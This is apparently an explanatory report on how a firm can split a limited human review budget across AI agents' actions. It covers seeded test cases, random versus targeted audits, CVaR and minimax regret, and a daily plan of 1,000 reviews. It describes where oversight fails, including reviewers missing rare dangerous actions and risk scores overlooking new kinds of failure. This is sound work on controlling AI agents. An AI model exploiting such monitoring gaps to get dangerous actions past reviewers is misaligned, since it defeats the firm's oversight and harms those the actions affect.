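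A firm has to test its reviewers during their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's regular screening over nine months. About 1 percent of the cases screened in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. A firm that tests its reviewers on a special batch full of dangerous actions would similarly underestimate how many they normally miss.

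The study also gives a reason besides fatigue to keep the queue short, which is that reviewers may miss a larger share of dangerous actions when those actions are rarer. In the five-band example, a 24 percent cap on missed danger escalates 1,000 actions, 76 of them dangerous, while a 10 percent cap escalates 4,500, 90 of them dangerous. If reviewers missed 12 percent of the dangerous actions in the short queue and 30 percent in the long one, they would stop 67 with the short queue and only 63 with the long one. The firm should expect a smaller effect than the radiologists showed, because they faced a much larger change in how common cancer was, but it can measure the effect with its own seeded cases.

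Ten seeded actions a day would use 1 percent of the oversight budget. Over 20 working days, reviewers would see 200 of them, and if they caught 80 percent, the standard error of that catch rate would be 2.8 percentage points. Comparing 100 seeded actions from the start of shifts with 100 from the end would give a standard error of 5.7 points for the difference, so the firm could detect a large decline but not a small one. It could use the results to replace Turan's assumed formula with a measured one.

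The firm should insert some seeded cases before the guard, so that they test the whole process. If the guard escalates 76 percent of dangerous actions and reviewers catch 80 percent of those, the firm stops only 61 percent overall. The cases should include subtle errors as well as obvious ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used defects such as a calculation that ignored refunds, and found that people didn't always fix a defect even when their checks produced evidence of it. The firm must also make sure that approving a seeded action does nothing. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so no dangerous command could run.

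Seeding is better for measuring reviewers than for improving them. In a simulated screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets helped people find more real ones. But in one experiment false alarms nearly tripled, so people were no better at telling targets from non-targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, had the same mixed effect. A firm that considers a missed danger 50 times as bad as a false alarm might still accept that trade if its reviewers have time for the extra alarms.

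## Combining criteria in one budget

The firm's one team of reviewers has to measure how often agents fail, stop dangerous actions in time and keep contractors honest. If the team aimed only to reduce expected harm on the day of code edits, customer messages and payments, it would use all 1,000 reviews on payments and prevent $20,000 of damage. But the firm would then learn nothing about the other 99,000 actions and deter nobody from exploiting them.

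### A minimum for every category

The simplest compromise is to guarantee every category a few random reviews and allocate the rest by expected harm. Suppose the firm moves 60 reviews a day from payments and gives 30 each to edits and messages. The payment reviews would have prevented 1,200 dollars of damage a day and the new ones prevent 21, so the guarantee costs about 1,180 dollars a day, or 6 percent of the damage prevented. After 20 working days, the firm has 600 random reviews in each of the two categories, enough to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for edits and 0.9 points for messages.

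This rule depends on a sensible choice of categories. With forty categories instead of three, a minimum of 30 reviews per category would take 1,200 reviews, more than the whole budget. The usual objection is that a fixed minimum requires as many reviews for a harmless category as for a dangerous one. It also gives little protection against rare disasters, since 30 reviews with no failures rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent.

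### Mixing the average with the maximum

Another approach puts both concerns into one score. Suppose the firm has ten categories of equal size and is choosing between two allocations. Each category's loss is the average number of dollars lost per action after review.

| Allocation | Losses in the ten categories | Mean | Maximum | Average of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine 1s and one 21 | 3 | 21 | 11 |
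| B | Ten 4s | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A has the lower mean and B the lower maximum. Let the score be (1 − w) × mean + w × maximum. A then scores 3 + 18w and B scores 4, so B is better whenever w is above 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. The worst category already counts for a tenth of the mean, so setting w to 1/18 raises its share of the score from 10 to 15 percent.

Using the mix requires managers to agree on w, which they cannot determine from the data. The maximum also depends on how the firm defines its categories. If it merges the worst category with one of the others, the merged category has an average loss of 11, so A's maximum falls from 21 to 11 and the threshold for w rises to 1/8, even though no action has become safer.

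Noise also inflates the largest estimate. If all ten categories really lose 4 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the largest estimate will average about 5.5. A firm that puts a lot of weight on the maximum will keep sending reviewers to whichever category had the highest estimate by chance last month.

### Averaging the worst share of outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes. With ten categories, the worst fifth is the worst two, so A scores (21 + 1)/2 = 11 and B scores 4. If a second category worsened from 1 to 21, CVaR would rise but the maximum would not. The firm can also apply CVaR to time, for example by averaging the losses on the worst 5 percent of days.

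Like w, the chosen share s sets the balance between the average and the worst case. When s is at least a tenth, A's CVaR is 1 + 2/s. B therefore has the lower CVaR for any share below two thirds, and A has the lower CVaR above that.

To use CVaR, a firm must estimate its worst outcomes, which are the ones it has seen least often. With 100 days of records, it estimates the average loss in the worst fifth from 20 days and in the worst hundredth from a single day. A catastrophe that has never happened isn't in the records. The other standard objection is that losses outside the tail don't affect CVaR. Ten losses of 4 have the same worst-fifth average as two losses of 4 and eight of 0, though the means are 4 and 0.8.

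### Worst loss or worst regret

Both of those scores need a loss for each category or outcome. Sometimes the firm knows only that the world could be in one of several states, such as one where its risk score works and one where the score misses a new kind of failure. Allocation X sends reviewers to the actions with the highest risk scores, and allocation Y spreads reviews evenly.

| Allocation | Loss if the score works | Loss if it misses a new failure | Largest loss | Largest regret |
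|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (targeted) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Y (even) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Minimax loss picks Y because its worst-case loss is 9, compared with 10 for X. Minimax regret picks X because Y does 7 worse than X if the score works, while X does only 1 worse than Y if the score fails. For a firm willing to use probabilities, choosing Y would make sense only if the chance of the score failing were above 7/8.

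Minimax loss and minimax regret both require a list of possible states but no probabilities. The standard objection to minimax loss is that it is too pessimistic. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic", and that it can lead doctors to choose the same treatment whatever a clinical trial finds. Minimax regret is less pessimistic. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) points out that a choice with a small maximum regret is nearly as good as the best choice in each state.

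The pessimism of minimax loss can make reviews appear worthless. Suppose a round of reviews would tell the firm with certainty whether its risk score works. Depending on the result, the firm would then choose X and lose 1, or choose Y and lose 9. The largest possible loss is still 9, which Y guarantees without any reviews, so minimax loss gives no reason to do them. Under minimax regret, the reviews are worth doing because they reduce the largest regret from 1 to 0.

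Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*. They study a system that asks someone to compare pairs of options and then recommends one. If the system may recommend any blend of the options, questions have no value under the worst-case utility criterion, which is minimax loss stated in terms of benefits, because the least helpful answers always leave the guarantee unchanged. The proof does not apply to regret.

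When a system has to choose from a fixed list of options, questions can help it raise worst-case utility or reduce worst-case regret. Vayanos and colleagues compared questions chosen for each goal in simulations with such lists, scoring the results on normalized scales. Questions chosen for worst-case utility gave a guaranteed utility of 0.84 and a worst-case regret of 0.58, while those chosen for regret gave a guaranteed utility of 0.75 and a worst-case regret of 0.53. Each set did better on its own measure, so a firm should choose its criterion before it decides what to ask reviewers. In a test with 25 possible policies for allocating housing to homeless people, one question chosen to minimize regret did better than ten random questions did on average.

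The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option that won't be chosen can change the choice among the others. Suppose a manager proposes allocation Z, which spends every review looking for the new kind of failure. It loses 20 if there is no such failure and 0 if there is. The largest regrets are now 10 for X, 9 for Y and 19 for Z, so the firm switches from X to Y because of a proposal it then rejects. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. The economist Charles Manski has replied that obeying this principle isn't a virtue in itself.

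*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes axioms for minimax regret, one of which limits the violation. A rejected option can't change the choice if, in each state, some existing option is at least as good. Z changes the choice only because it would be the best option in the bad state. A firm that uses minimax regret should therefore fix its list of serious options before calculating anything, so that a manager can't steer the result by adding to the list.

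The firm may also be able to mix X and Y. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that with two options, each better in some state, the minimax-regret choice is always a mixture. Here the firm would use Y with probability 1/8 and X otherwise, which lowers the largest expected regret from 1 to 7/8. If losses change in proportion to the split, it could instead give an eighth of its reviews to the even spread every day. This is one argument for assigning some reviews without using the risk score, even when the score is probably good.

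### Good results now or good estimates later

A weighted score can also combine protection with measurement. Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues (2017), in *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. Its score is

w × average reward − (1 − w) × average estimation error

For the firm, the reward would be the harm that a review prevents. At w = 1, every review goes to the category with the highest average reward. At w = 0, only the accuracy of the estimates matters, and the ideal number of reviews in a category is proportional to σ^(2/3). This is closer to an even split than Neyman allocation, because the score adds up standard errors instead of variances.

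Each weight w corresponds to maximizing the reward subject to some minimum accuracy, so managers who can't agree on a weight can instead discuss how accurate the estimates need to be.

Their algorithm, ForcingBalance, starts from even sampling and works like this:

1. If any option has fewer than about √t samples after t steps, sample the one with the fewest.
2. Otherwise, calculate the best split from the current estimates.
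3. Sample the option that is furthest below its share of that split.

Step 1 sets a minimum number of reviews per category, which is 10 after 100 total reviews, 32 after 1,000 and 100 after 10,000. Because this minimum shrinks as a share of the total, it partly answers Yamin's objection to fixed minimum shares.

Erraqabi and colleagues tested ForcingBalance in simulations based on 34,197 players of a mathematics game with 64 versions. The reward was how long players kept going. With w = 0.95, ForcingBalance earned 94.2 percent of the highest possible reward, and its estimation error was 14 percent above that of an even split. A method that maximized only reward earned 97.1 percent, but its error was 88 percent above the even split's. The even split earned 91.7 percent, so the versions differed little and a bad choice lost little reward. In the firm's example, a payment review prevents 100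 times as much damage as a code-edit review, so using reviews for measurement would sacrifice far more.

### Revenue and an estimate from the same tax audits

The US tax agency, which runs separate random and targeted audits, also faces this trade-off, but its cases differ much more from one another. Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

The researchers treated the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. Results became available a year later, so the choices in the first two years were random. A model with 500 inputs predicted how much extra tax each audit would find. They repeated the exercise 20 times with different subsets of the data.

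Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. Audit the returns with the highest predictions. In the best versions, these took 80 percent of the budget, or 480 audits.
2. Sort the other returns into groups by predicted amount.
3. Draw the remaining 120 at random, with a higher chance for riskier groups and a minimum chance for every group.
4. Weight each result by its inclusion probability to estimate the average for all taxpayers.

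The bias below is how far the estimates were off on average, and the spread is their standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true value.

| Method | Revenue (millions of dollars) | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | 43.6 | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% highest, 10% random, estimate from the model | 41.3 | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
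| Same audits, estimate from the random tenth | 41.3 | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | 41.5 | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more precision | 40.5 | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Fully random | 12.7 | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling collected 93 percent as much revenue as pure targeting and more than three times as much as random audits. It also offered a better tradeoff between revenue and precision than adding random audits to targeted ones. When random audits took 40 percent of the budget, the estimate from those audits alone had a spread of 20.6 percent, but revenue fell to $33.1 million.

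The unbiased estimate had a large spread. Counting bias and spread together, the typical error was 26.8 percent for its more precise version, 21.5 percent for pure targeting and 10.5 percent for the model-based estimate with a tenth of audits random. A firm that wants the closest guess for internal planning might reasonably choose the model-based estimate. Henderson and colleagues reject it for public policy because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. A firm reporting to a regulator is in a similar position, since it can average out spread over many months but not a bias it doesn't know about.

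Henderson and colleagues left deterrence out of the study because modeling it requires strong assumptions about what taxpayers know. They note, however, that the minimum chance in step 3 could help deter cheating because it keeps every group at some risk of audit.

The agency has changed its own research audits in a similar direction. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the annual sample shrank from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 4,000 for 2021. AI models now help to choose the returns. The agency draws the first 1,500 at random from groups based on how much a return might reveal about new kinds of noncompliance, and every return has some chance of selection. The other 2,500 are returns for which an audit is likely to change the tax substantially.

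The redesign cut the number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to workers with low and moderate incomes, from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500 a year. This would roughly double the standard error for that group, an increase that a minimum sample size could have limited. GAO also criticized the agency for adopting the new method before fully evaluating it and without a written plan to do so.

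### A plan for 1,000 reviews

The firm could divide its day in a similar way.

| Share | Reviews | How staff choose them | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 700 | Largest expected saving per minute, before the action takes effect | Stop harm |
| Random | 200 | 10 from each of ten categories and 100 from all actions, after the fact | Measure and deter |
| Exploratory | 100 | At random from new or unfamiliar kinds of action | Find what the risk score misses |

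These numbers are a starting point, but the firm can calculate how much protection it would lose by using them. In the example with five bands of risk, 1,000 targeted reviews by perfect reviewers catch 76 of the day's 100 dangerous actions, and 700 catch 64. Moving 30 percent of the reviews away from targeting gives up 312 of the 2,876 units of harm prevented, or 11 percent. The loss is proportionally smaller because the plan moves the targeted reviews that prevent the least harm.

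A single day's draws are too few to act on, but over a month of 20 working days the random share gives every category 200 reviews. If all 200 are clean, the category's failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent. The 2,000 draws from all actions give an estimated overall failure rate of 0.7 percent, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points.

The exploratory share is for cases that the other two mostly miss, such as actions with a tool the agents got last week or payments from newcomers whom the bank's system blocks by default. Staff should draw these cases at random from a list and record each case's probability of selection, as they do for the other shares. They can then include every review in the monthly estimate, weighted using that probability. Where contractors could profit from cheating, the firm should base the audit probabilities on the possible gain and use part of the targeted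 share for those audits.

Once a month, the firm can use the results to reallocate reviews. The most important signal is a failure that the risk score didn't predict. Suppose the score implies that 0.2 percent of unflagged actions fail. Staff should then find about four failures among the roughly 1,900 unflagged actions in the month's 2,000 draws. If the score is right, they will find eight or more only 4 percent of the time. Eight failures would justify moving perhaps 100 reviews a day from the targeted share to the exploratory one until the firm has retrained the score. This test would miss a doubling of the failure rate in about half of all months.

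The firm should also compare the last 100 targeted reviews each day with the 100 exploratory ones. If the targeted ones changed 10 decisions in a month and the exploratory ones changed 40 of similar importance, the exploratory share is too small. When exploration finds a serious new failure, the firm should add it to the risk score so that targeted reviews cover it. If no new kind of failure appears for months, the firm can move some exploratory reviews back to the targeted share, but it should keep a few because the agents and their tools will change.

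Seeded test cases show whether the targeted queue is too long. If reviewers catch 85 percent of them early in a shift but 60 percent late in the shift, the firm can shorten the queue and use the time saved for random audits, which can wait until reviewers are fresh.

The firm needs separate evidence on whether audits deter overcharging. It can vary the audit rate at random among contractors and see whether overcharging falls where audits are more frequent. If it does, those audits are worth more than the money they recover. Otherwise, the firm can cut them back to the number it needs for measurement.

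On a day with a surge of dangerous actions, staff will want to drop the random audits. Losing one day's draws out of 20 days' worth raises the standard error by less than 3 percent, which does little harm as long as staff don't count the missing draws as clean and the surge day isn't the one the firm most needs to measure. If the firm drops the audits every busy day, its estimate will describe only its quiet days. When a backlog forced the tax agency to shrink its research sample for 2020, it kept the 1,500 random audits and dropped the 2,500 targeted ones. This was easier for the agency than it would be for the firm, because the agency also had a separate program of targeted audits.
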